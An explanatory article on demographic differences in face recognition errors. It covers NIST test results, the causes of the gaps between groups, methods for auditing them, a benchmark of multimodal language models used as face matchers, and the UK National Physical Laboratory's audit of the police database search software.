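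In the first row, the FMR rises from about one in 15,000 to about one in 50. Multiplying the three averages gives 307, so the extreme ratio is roughly as expected if the effects of region, sex and age compound.

Even one in 15,000 is about twice 0.00003, the overall rate the threshold is meant to produce. The Eastern European men probably have the lowest rate of any group. If so, the overall rate must include many pairs that are easier to tell apart, because an average can't be lower than every value in it. A buyer who sets a matcher to an advertised FMR should therefore expect a higher rate among people who resemble each other, whatever their group.

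The gaps don't reliably shrink as the software improves. The federation looked at eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC had reduced their ratios for region, sex and age over time. SenseTime's had grown, and the other companies' results were mixed. The federation measured these trends with correlations, which show how steady a trend is but not how large. With as few as four versions, a strong correlation can easily arise by chance. More recently, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms had changed but the gaps remained.

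### Why missed matches differ less

A strict threshold is far above the typical score for two different people, so only a few unusually similar pairs reach it. A small upward shift in one group's scores can multiply its false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people in group A follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the threshold is four points above their average. The false match rate (FMR) is about 1 in 32,000. If group B's scores have the same spread but average 0.8 points higher, its FMR is about 1 in 1,500, or 22 times as high.

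Two good photographs of the same person usually score far above the threshold in every group, so the same small shift rarely causes a miss. Most of the remaining misses have other causes, and Grother lists very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, childhood and injury. If 1% of pairs in both groups include a picture too blurred to match, both groups will have an FNMR of about 1%, even though their false match rates differ by a factor of 22.

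Which groups have more misses varies with the quality of the photos. Grother and colleagues found the fewest misses among White and African American people in the mugshots, which police took with a standardized set-up. In the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more misses than others.

Age can also greatly affect accuracy. Grother gives results for a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which searched a gallery of 1.6 million for people photographed ten years earlier. It missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men whose earlier picture was taken in their early teens. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60.

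NIST's summary tables exaggerate how much more false match rates vary between groups than false non-match rates do. The highest and lowest false match rates come from 50 groups, but the highest and lowest false non-match rates come only from comparisons between regions, and more groups give more extreme values. Comparing regions in both cases is fairer, and false match rates still vary much more.

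### How far to trust the ratios

Some of the false matches may come from mistakes in the records. If one person is on file under two names, NIST will count a correct match between the two pictures as an error. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such mistakes may be more common in some countries than in others.

Mislabelled identities are unlikely to explain the largest verification gaps. Suppose a group has 1,000 identities in the test, but 50 people are each listed as two identities. Of the roughly 500,000 pairs of identities, 50 would then be the same person, or one in 10,000. Errors on that scale would more than double a true false match rate (FMR) of one in 15,000 but barely change a rate of one in 50, so they would tend to make the ratio between the two rates too small.

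Searches are much more sensitive to this problem because each one covers the whole gallery. If one in 500 people who are supposedly absent from a gallery is in it under another name, even a perfect algorithm will have a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2%. Twins also raise false positive rates, but by Grother's figures identical twins make up 0.3% of people in East Asia and 0.7% in the United States, so twins are a poor explanation for high rates among East Asians.

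Country of birth is a rough substitute for race. NIST chose countries with little recent migration between continents, which excluded the United States, Britain and France. It also grouped people from Senegal to Nigeria together as West Africans. The ratio of 23 therefore can't be applied directly to Black and White Americans. The 2019 mugshot tests come closer to that comparison and also showed more false matches for African Americans, but they used older algorithms.

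Photographs from different countries may also differ in camera and lighting. This objection is weaker for the false match test, because its portraits came from application offices where staff used a dedicated camera and a uniform pose.

The extreme ratio of 358 is less certain than the averages. The sample of older West African women is probably small, and a few people with common facial features could cause many of the group's false matches. Picking the highest and lowest of 50 rates also tends to exaggerate the gap, because chance pushes some rates up and others down. The ratio of 23 is steadier because it averages over both sexes, all five age bands and ten algorithms.

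Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation that error rates in practice differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. (Klare's 2025 talk for the developer ROC, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, covers progress in accuracy.) The estimate deserves some weight because a developer sees how its software performs for customers, but Klare's company also has a commercial interest in a low figure. The federation gives no data for the estimate and doesn't say which groups or which kind of error it covers. A factor of 1.5 would be unremarkable for false non-matches, but would contradict NIST's results for most algorithms if it referred to false matches.

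NIST's photographs are also better than many that police use. According to the federation, the algorithm that missed only one in 500 matches between mugshots missed about one in 30 when it compared visa portraits with pictures from a kiosk. The gap in false matches appears even with good pictures, as NIST points out in reply to critics of its test images. Poor pictures could widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm, but nobody has yet measured this properly.

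### The argument that the rates are tiny

Industry groups and some policy analysts answered the 2019 study by pointing to the absolute error rates. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that an algorithm can be highly accurate even if its error rates differ between groups. It reports that five of the 17 most accurate verification algorithms missed fewer than 1% of matches in every group, at a false match rate of 0.01%. In one set of photographs, another algorithm missed fewer than 1% of matches for everyone except Somali and Liberian women under 45, for whom it missed fewer than 1.4%.

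These figures are good evidence about misses, where the gaps were smallest to begin with. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* adds that the more accurate algorithms had smaller differences between groups. That was generally true in 2019, but the algorithm with the ratio of 358 was the most accurate one in the 2025 table.

In verification, the argument has some merit even for false matches. Nearly everyone at a passport gate is using their own passport, so a false match can happen only when an impostor uses someone else's, which is rare. A false match mainly threatens the border agency's security.

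The argument is much weaker for searches, because each search gives the algorithm many chances to be wrong. NIST (2022) extends the earlier formula for searches to galleries that contain several groups. As long as the rates are small, the FPIR for people in group $i$ is approximately

$$\text{FPIR}_i \approx \sum_j \text{FMR}_{ij}\,n_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of people from group $j$ in the gallery and $\text{FMR}_{ij}$ is the rate of false matches between the two groups.

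NIST gives an invented example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. Even at these low rates, about 20% of searches for women who are not in the gallery return a false match, compared with 0.8% of such searches for men.

The search test that NIST described in December 2025 uses a gallery of 349,746 people and a probe set of 654,431 people, all adults from four regions. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. In one example, roughly two in five searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned a false match, about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women.

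Part of that gap comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. Dividing each group's FPIR by the number of women from that group in the gallery, as NIST does to estimate the underlying FMR, reduces the ratio from 200 to about 60. This correction works only for algorithms that compare the probe with every photograph separately.

Other algorithms did far better, and one kept every group's FPIR within three times the rate for Eastern European women. A buyer can avoid much of the problem by choosing an algorithm carefully. NIST also advises setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives, although a stricter threshold makes the system miss more genuine matches in every group.

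### Rekognition and the make-up of the gallery

The dispute between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) over Rekognition, described earlier, was also partly about the make-up of the gallery. The software falsely matched 28 members of Congress (about 5%) to mugshots, and a disproportionate number of those members were people of color.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon objected to the threshold and also said that the racial pattern could have come from the mugshots. If people of color were overrepresented in them, members of color had more chances of a false match.

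In principle, a matcher can have the same false match rate (FMR) for two groups and still produce more false matches in searches for the group with more people in the gallery. Suppose the FMR is 1 in 100,000 among Black people and the same among White people, and the matcher never matches a Black person to a White person. If the gallery contains 15,000 Black and 5,000 White people, about 14% of searches for Black people who aren't in it will return a false match, compared with 5% for White people.

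The ACLU's count alone can't show how much of the result came from the matcher and how much from the gallery of mugshots. A second search, using a gallery with equal numbers of people from each group, would have helped, as would repeating the test at the 99% threshold that Amazon recommended for police. The federation takes the result as some indication that Rekognition made more false matches on people of color at the default threshold, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

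The pattern can still do harm, despite Amazon's point. A police force with a similar collection of mugshots would get similarly unequal results, even from an unbiased matcher. An audit of a search system should therefore report both the FPIR with the real gallery, which reflects what people will experience, and the FMR within each group, which is a better measure of the software itself.

### Language models as matchers

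Multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, can also compare faces. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, a benchmark from March 2026, gave nine open models pairs of photographs and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each pair was to show the same person. It treated the answers as similarity scores. Eight of the models were general-purpose, from families such as Qwen and Idefics, and the ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on faces. The analysis left out one general-purpose model, LLaVA-NeXT, because it gave only two different scores.

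The researchers took 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, a collection of still pictures and video frames. Each comparison could involve many images of a person. They also took 24,000 pairs of photographs from Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), 6,000 for each of four ethnic groups. They summarized accuracy with the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are the same and is 50% for guessing.

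| Model | EER on IJB-C | EER on RFW | RFW, African | RFW, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 29.5% | 35.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 34.4% | 39.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 26.3% |
| Valley2 | 16.2% | 39.7% | 45.9% | 30.3% |
| Ovis1.5 | 30.9% | 49.2% | 52.8% | 45.1% |

According to the benchmark's paper, results were much worse on RFW because it has fewer images of each person and the models' scores are averaged over all the images. RFW's deliberately difficult pairs probably contributed too.

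None of these models matches faces nearly as well as a dedicated matcher. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.1%, over 30 times looser than in NIST's false match test, the best of them recognized only 26% of same-person pairs on IJB-C.

All eight remaining models had their highest EER on African faces in RFW. The table understates the gaps users would encounter, because each group's EER is calculated at its own threshold. At one shared threshold, FaceLLM-8B's highest and lowest false match rates for the groups differed by 47.8 percentage points and a factor of 4.76, which implies rates of about 60% and 13%.

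On IJB-C, five of the eight models did worst on Caucasian faces, which the benchmark presents as a reversal of the usual pattern, but the evidence is thin. FaceLLM-8B's EER was 5.5% for Caucasian people and 4.7% for African people, but the sample had only about 670 comparisons between African people. Even if all of them were independent, the 95% interval for the African figure would run from about 3% to 6.5%. Some models also failed to give a usable score for more than a quarter of the comparisons, and the results would not show whether this happened more often for some groups than others.

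Gaps between men and women were smaller. At a shared threshold on the IJB-C benchmark, FaceLLM-8B's false match rates for men and women differed by only 2% in relative terms. Ovis1.5 had the most equal false match rates across ethnic groups on the RFW benchmark, but only because its answers were no better than chance.

The models in the benchmark have at most 8 billion parameters, and most came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models now on sale. Testing those would take a lot of computing. Even these small models each took about 20 days on a high-end chip to run the 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, while NIST's false match tests use more than a billion pairs.

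## Testing why groups differ

A gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. If a passport gate rejects more Black travellers than White ones, the lighting may be poor, or the matcher may have learned from too few Black faces. The airport can fix the lighting, but only the developer can retrain the matcher.

These causes are hard to separate in collected photographs because groups differ in several ways at once. Police took the mugshots in MORPH under controlled lighting, yet *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) measured an average facial brightness of 139 for African American men and 188 for White men. Hairstyle, make-up, camera angle and the size of the face in the picture can also vary with race, age or gender.

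The size of a gap can therefore depend heavily on the test set. *Reassessing demographic bias in face attribute classification* evaluated the same three model designs on two collections of web photographs. The gap between races was 0.11 to 0.13 on FairFace and 0.47 to 0.49 on UTKFace. The designs were the same, so the fourfold difference must come from the photographs, the labels or the way each set divides people into groups.

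### Missed matches and false matches

The type of error is a first clue to why groups differ. According to NIST, missed matches depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can under-expose dark skin or over-expose pale skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people from an awkward angle. Women are shorter on average, so such a camera could produce a gender gap in missed matches.

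False matches can be more common in one group even with excellent photographs, because the matcher may produce templates that are too similar for members of that group. The Federation of American Scientists gives an extreme example: a network trained on pictures of only one Black person would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn what distinguishes one Black person from another.

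However, the two kinds of cause overlap. Kotwal and Marcel describe experiments in which underexposed and overexposed pictures produced more false matches, perhaps because bad exposure hides the details that distinguish people. An auditor who finds a gap in false matches should still check the lighting.

### Training data

Common training sets contain mostly White faces. MS1MV3, which has about 5 million images, is 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian, according to *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022).

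The best evidence that group differences depend partly on the algorithm comes from a 2011 study of Western and East Asian algorithms. The Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, and the East Asian algorithms did the reverse. Poor photographs of one group can't explain this, since they would have made both sets of algorithms less accurate on that group. The Federation of American Scientists considers training data the likely reason. Kotwal and Marcel also blame the design of the algorithms. The cause is hard to establish because developers rarely disclose their training data.

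A group's share of the training data doesn't exactly predict how accurately a network identifies its members. *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* examined VGG-Face, a network whose training set was 87% White. The network identified White faces better than Asian faces. But it did not do significantly better on Black faces than on Asian faces, although the training set had four times as many Black people as Asian people.

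Balancing the training data doesn't reliably remove the gap either. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes matchers trained on five mixes, from all men to all women. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not make the matchers equally accurate for both. The mix with 75% women came closest to equal accuracy, but it was generally not the most accurate for women, for men or overall.

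In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained models on 89 racial mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. With the balanced mix, accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 80.7% across four racial groups, with a variance of 13.5. Raising the African share to 30% cut the variance to 8.2 and left average accuracy unchanged.

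That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the balanced model may have done badly by chance. Of the 44 mixes closest to balance, 39 had a lower variance than the balanced one, including a mix with 30% Caucasian faces, so adding African faces and adding Caucasian faces both seem to help. Larger shifts from balance are more informative. The variance was 9.4 with 40% African faces and 16.5 with 40% Caucasian faces.

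More recent results are also mixed. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* trained the same matcher on a balanced set and on one that roughly follows the world's population. The table shows the Gini coefficient for each kind of error (lower is more equal).

| Training set | Images | RFW, false matches | RFW, missed matches | BFW, false matches | BFW, missed matches |
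|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT-Balancedface | 1.3 million | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BUPT-Globalface | 2 million | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

With the unbalanced set, false matches were much less equal across groups on BFW, but missed matches were more equal on both tests. The unbalanced set is also 50% larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of size.

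The same paper's DeSCon-Hard method works directly on the similarity scores. During training, it pushes each face away from the ten most similar faces of other people in the same group. On BFW, this lowered the Gini coefficient for false matches from 0.64 to 0.34 with the larger network, but only from 0.44 to 0.42 with the smaller one. The improvement supports the idea that false matches happen when the model places different people's faces too close together, though its size depends on the network.

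### Face size in a balanced set

Groups with equal numbers of people in a training set can still differ in other ways. *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes BUPT-Balancedface, which has about 7,000 celebrities in each of four groups, chosen from an existing web collection using recorded nationality and the Face++ service. Gwilliam and colleagues later found that its Asian and Indian faces tended to fill more of the picture than its African and Caucasian ones. In the RFW test set, face sizes were similar for all four groups and close to those of the African and Caucasian training faces.

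They also trained separate models on each group. These are the accuracies for ArcFace:

| Trained only on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

The model trained on Asian faces was worse at matching Asian faces than the models trained on African or Caucasian faces. This may be because it was trained on close-ups and tested on smaller faces. The accuracies alone don't show that Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart.

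Face size may be a cause, but this is unproven because Gwilliam and colleagues did not retrain the models with all faces at the same size. A developer could test it fairly easily by cropping and aligning every face with the same detector before training, as *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* does. This should remove most of the difference in size, though not any difference in sharpness.

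### Skin tone

Krishnapriya and colleagues tested the effect of skin tone only among African American men in the MORPH dataset, to reduce the influence of face shape and hairstyle. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes two experiments.

The researchers first used two matchers to compare photographs of different men. From each matcher's results, they took one set of pairs that scored just above the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, high enough to risk a false match, and another set from the middle of the score range. Three people rated the skin tone in every picture from I to VI. If dark skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have contained more dark faces, but the ratings were almost the same in both sets.

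The second experiment corrected the colours against the grey background and used six raters as well as software. The correction shifted the ratings of one man's 150 pictures from mostly I–III to mostly III–V. Again, the high-scoring pairs were no darker than the others.

This is good evidence against a large effect among these men. It is weaker evidence about the difference between very light and very dark skin, since almost nobody in the first experiment had a rating of I or II. Errors in the ratings could also have hidden a small effect.

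Other studies do find an effect of skin tone. Kotwal and Marcel's review includes a 2019 test of eleven commercial systems in which transactions were slower and less accurate for people with darker skin. Skin reflectance predicted performance better than race did. The size of the effect varied between systems, which suggests that the cameras mattered. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites another study in which accuracy was generally worse for darker skin but improved again for the darkest skin.

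Some of these findings are compatible because they concern different errors. The 2019 test found lower similarity scores between pictures of the same person, which lead to missed matches, while Krishnapriya and colleagues studied false matches. Dark skin could cause missed matches through bad exposure without raising the scores between pictures of different people.

### Image difficulty

*Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* summarizes a study of four algorithms in which racial bias grew as the images became more difficult. Kotwal and Marcel also report that better image quality narrowed the gap between African American and White people in MORPH, mainly by removing very low scores for pairs of pictures of the same person.

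Harder photographs raise everyone's error rates, so the difference between two groups can grow while the ratio stays the same. An auditor should check both the difference and the ratio before concluding that a system handles one group's difficult photographs especially badly. Difficulty should also be measured independently of the matcher, which was not done for the hard frames in UFPR-PEs.

### Matching photographs on visible face area

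One way to test a suspected cause of a difference between groups is to compare photographs in which that factor is the same across the groups. Albiero and colleagues did this for hair, which covers more of the face in women's photographs than in men's.

1. Software marked which pixels in each photograph showed the face, leaving out hair, neck and clothes.
2. The researchers found the area that showed face in at least 10% of the women's pictures, and masked everything outside it in all pictures, including the men's.
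3. For each woman's picture, they chose the man's picture whose visible face area overlapped most with it.
4. They recalculated the error rates on these pictures without changing the matcher.

In MORPH, women's false non-match rate (FNMR) fell to the men's level or slightly below it, even though the matcher was trained on too few women. Unequal training data therefore can't be the main reason for the original gap in missed matches. In a set of photos of Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but did not close. Make-up was more common in that set, and balancing the photos for make-up reduced women's missed matches further.

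Women's false match rate (FMR) remained higher than men's. Albiero and colleagues grouped faces by similarity and concluded that women's faces may be inherently more alike than men's. This is hard to establish because measured similarity depends on the features used to compare faces. A model that has learned too little about women's faces could also make their faces appear more alike.

Matching discards many photographs. Only 4,730 of the 10,941 pictures of White women remained, and the result may not apply to the rest. Matching also equalizes only what the researcher has measured.

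Stratifying keeps more of the data. The auditor divides the photographs into bands by brightness, sharpness or head angle, and compares groups within each band. The auditor then averages each group's rates across the bands, using the same weights for every group, to get an overall figure. This fails when a band contains almost nobody from one group. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* divided the MORPH dataset into five bands by brightness and found very few pairs of African American pictures in the two brightest bands.

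Equalizing brightness is also questionable. A well-exposed picture of a man with very dark skin may fall in the same brightness band as an under-exposed picture of a man with lighter skin. Comparing the two removes some of the effect of skin tone along with the effect of lighting.

### Changing one feature of a generated face

Image generators allow a more direct experiment. The researcher generates a face, then makes a second version, changing only one feature, such as hair length. People check that the edit worked and that nothing else visibly changed. The researcher then runs the system on both versions and repeats the process for many faces. If the output consistently differs between versions, the edit caused the difference.

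The CausalFace set, which is used to test face matching, contains 48,000 pairs of pictures of 10,200 imaginary people. Kotwal and Marcel say that its makers varied pose, age, expression and lighting while trying to keep each person's identity the same, and collected 555,000 human judgements to check the results.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used altered faces to test gender classifiers. Albiero and colleagues report that this study found biases due to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not skin colour. This suggests that hairstyle might explain part of the gap in Gender Shades, where it could have been correlated with skin type.

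Suppose a classifier misclassifies 12% of women with short hair and 2% of women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. If 60% of darker-skinned women and 20% of lighter-skinned women in the test have short hair, an audit by skin type would find an error rate of 8% for darker-skinned women and 4% for lighter-skinned women, even though changing the skin colour of a face would have no effect.

The researcher therefore also needs to measure how common the feature is in each group. Without this measurement, the researcher knows what the classifier reacts to but not how much of the gap that reaction explains.

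Changing one feature of a face image without changing others is hard. Image generators learn from photographs in which skin tone, hair and face shape vary together, so a request for darker skin may also widen the nose. Human checkers can miss small changes that affect the software. In matching tests, they must also judge whether an edited face still shows the same person, and people are generally worse at recognizing faces of races other than their own. It's best to confirm results from edited images on real photographs.

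### Searching for hidden groups

The first two methods need a suspect. *CIFA* instead searches for combinations of demographic group and setting in which a system does badly. It tests gender classifiers in four steps:

1. Label each photograph by race, age or gender, and by context. For FairFace and UTKFace, the context is brightness and fine detail, each divided into low, medium and high. For CelebA, it includes blur, glasses and make-up.
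2. Calculate accuracy for each demographic group and each context separately.
3. Combine the labels, drop groups below a minimum size, and rank the rest by accuracy.
4. Retrain the classifier with methods meant to help weak groups, and repeat the audit with the same group definitions.

On UTKFace, one classifier was 92.3% accurate overall. Its accuracy was 86.6% on bright pictures, its worst single context, and 65.9% in the worst combined group.

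That group was probably very small. The paper doesn't give its size, but 29 correct answers out of 44 would give 65.9%, and the other low scores also fit groups of about 30 to 45 pictures. With 44 pictures, the 95% interval runs from 51% to 78%. Choosing the worst of many groups also tends to exaggerate the problem. But if the true accuracy were 92%, 15 errors in 44 pictures would occur less than once in a million times, so the weakness is probably real.

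The effect of retraining is hard to judge because some groups are small. Giving more weight to rare groups raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.2%, which is consistent with 23 correct answers out of 31. If that was the count, a different group had become the worst. Group DRO, which concentrates training on the groups with the largest errors, reduced the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy from 26.4 to 16.7 points, but about 3 points of that reduction came from a fall in overall accuracy. No method worked best on every dataset.

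An auditor can reduce the exaggeration by searching for weak groups in half of the photographs and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them in the other half. The context labels remain a problem, since fine detail can reflect wrinkles and brightness can reflect skin tone. Even a reliable result shows only where the classifier fails, so the auditor still has to find out why.

### When to repair

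Some repairs are worth making before anyone has proved the cause. If missed matches are concentrated in dark photographs, an airport can improve the lighting and repeat the audit. The experiment on visible face area also justifies trying to reduce missed matches among women, for example by letting phone users store several pictures with different hairstyles. The experiment does not suggest that this would reduce false matches.

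Retraining is reasonable if the developer will test the new version on photographs from another source. The Federation of American Scientists attributes Microsoft's rapid improvement after Gender Shades to better-balanced data. A buyer should still ask for the new error rates in every group, because a certificate that the groups were equal in number would not have revealed the face sizes in BUPT-Balancedface.

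A low score in one of CIFA's small groups is only tentative evidence of a problem, and the right response is to collect more photographs of that group. Differences in face size or brightness are only possible explanations until an experiment shows that removing them narrows the gap between groups. The skin-tone results from MORPH don't justify leaving darker-skinned people out of an audit, because a system can still make more errors on them for some other reason.

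## A complete audit: the UK police database search

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the image police search with usually comes from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media account. The software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, returns the custody photographs that look most like that image, and a trained operator passes any likely match to the investigating officer. The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test the software for differences by ethnicity, gender and age, and published the results in December 2025.

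### The people, the photographs and the searches

NPL reused photographs from its earlier test of a different product, NEC's NeoFace, for two police forces (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The photographs show 401 people who agreed to the use of their pictures in such tests. Most came from acting and extras agencies, and a group of under-18s came from the Police Cadets. The participants stated their own ethnicity and gender: 98 were Asian, 111 Black, 168 White, and 24 mixed or other. NPL gives no separate results for the last group. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

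The 3,914 photographs of these people are custody-style portraits, pictures taken on a phone like the ones police officers carry, pictures from ordinary cameras, and selfies. NPL put one custody-style portrait of each person into the gallery, along with nearly 180,000 real custody photographs of about 116,000 people. The gallery had about 30,000 photographs from each of six groups defined by ethnicity and gender.

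NPL ran one search with each of the remaining 3,513 pictures, all of people who were in the gallery. It then ran a second set of searches with all 3,914 pictures, removing each person's portrait from the gallery when searching for that person. The correct result for each search in the second set is an empty list.

Some of NPL's small decisions affected the counts. If the software couldn't process a photograph, NPL treated the search as having returned nobody. For 28 pictures with odd results, staff could mark the eyes by hand and rerun the search, as police operators can. The volunteers also included a pair of identical twins, and comparing a picture of one with a picture of the other gave scores as high as comparing two pictures of the same person. NPL excluded these comparisons from the false positive results. This is reasonable because twins are rare, but each twin had about ten pictures,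 so including the comparisons could have added half a percentage point to the overall false positive rate.

### How the threshold changes the result

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more. It couldn't process the remaining picture, a selfie of a Black man. An audit of only these searches would have found almost no errors and no difference between groups. But without a threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a list of wrong people.

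The next table gives the share of searches for people not in the database that returned someone (FPIR) and the share of searches for people in the database that found the right person (TPIR).

| Threshold | FPIR | TPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

At 0.90 nobody was wrongly listed, so there was no gap in false positives. At lower thresholds the gaps were large:

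| Group searched for | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

For each ethnic group as a whole, the FPIR at 0.80 was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

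When the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of Black women's false positive rate to White women's falls from roughly 100 to 5, but the difference between the rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio of 100 is very uncertain because it depends on so few errors. The rate of 0.04% for White people has a standard error of 0.04%, which is what errors on a single person, and probably a single photograph, would produce. One more false positive for a White woman could have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women is much better established, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%.

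A threshold of 0.90 removes the gap in false positives but creates one in missed matches. At 0.90, the software found 97.9% of the Asian people, 91.3% of the White people and 86.9% of the Black people. Black men had the lowest rate, at 83.0%, although they had few false positives at a threshold of 0.80.

### Testing whether the gaps are due to chance

To compare two groups, NPL used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the groups' average rates by its standard error:

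$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}},$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the averages and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their standard errors. For Black women and Black men at 0.80, the difference is 9.5 points and its standard error is 2.6, so $t$ is about 3.6. If the software treated the two groups alike, chance would produce a value this far from zero less than once in a thousand tests.

For three or more groups, NPL used analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. A significant result means that at least one group differs from the rest, and a further test is needed to find out which.

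The standard errors suggest that NPL allowed for having several photographs of the same person. The 60 Black women account for about 590 of the searches. If those searches were independent, the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points, but the published figure is 2.6. With a standard error that large, the searches carry about as much information as 130 photographs of different people.

White men had no false positives at 0.80, and NPL lists their standard error as 0.0%. As described earlier, a standard error of zero is misleading for groups with no errors. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their false positive rate is about 0.4% if every photograph counts as independent, and 3.5% if each of the 86 men counts only once.

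NPL did not correct for the number of tests because it judged that the evaluation did not need it. Its two tables of results contain 12 main tests, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.004. The ethnic gaps in both kinds of error would remain significant, as would the gap in false positives between Black women and Black men, but the overall gap in false positives between women and men (p = 0.025) would not. NPL also chose to test false positives at 0.80 because differences were visible there, but the same groups fare worst at 0.75 and 0.70, so the main finding doesn't depend on that choice.

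### Three ways to count as equitable

NPL considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three criteria:

1. Performance does not vary between groups, for example because there are no false positives at the threshold in use.
2. Performance varies, but the variation is not statistically significant.
3. The variation is inconsequential for the people affected, given the threshold and gallery that the police actually use.

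The second criterion is the weakest, because a small test can easily miss a real gap. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women had an FPIR of 1.2% and White people had no false positives, but NPL considered the variation too small to be statistically significant. The criterion would be safer if it also required a test large enough to detect a gap that matters.

The third criterion depends on who bears the error. When police search for an unknown person seen on a security camera, a false match does that person no harm. The harm falls on someone in the gallery, whom an investigator may start to treat as a suspect. (It's different when an officer photographs someone in the street to check their identity, because a false match then affects the person in front of the officer.)

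The FPIR for Black women describes searches for Black women, but the people at risk are those whose custody photographs the search returns. These people are usually, but not always, from the same group as the person searched for, so NPL also counted the candidates returned from each group.

### Who is searched for

The 401 volunteers don't resemble the people police search for, so NPL reweighted the searches in three ways: equally across the six groups, by each group's share of the population in the 2021 census, and by each group's share of arrests. The table shows the group of the top candidate in searches, at a threshold of 0.70, for people who were not in the gallery. The column with each group's share of arrests is calculated from the counts in NPL's report.

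| Group | Share of candidates, equal weights | Share of candidates, census weights | Share of arrests | Share of candidates, arrest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 17% | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 15% | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 15% | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 33% | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 16% | 69% | 29% |
| Searches that return anyone | 34% | 15% | | 13% |

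With the arrest weights, most searches are for White men, who have the lowest FPIR, so fewer searches return a false candidate. With equal weights, about 126 of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database would wrongly put a Black woman at the top of the list, and about 14 would wrongly put a White man there. With the arrest weights, the numbers are about 12 and 38.

NPL concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than the algorithm's bias does. The figures support this, but the algorithm's bias remains after the reweighting. Black women account for 1% of the searches and 9% of the false candidates, while White men account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the false candidates. Asian men come up as false candidates almost as often as White men, although police search for them about a tenth as often.

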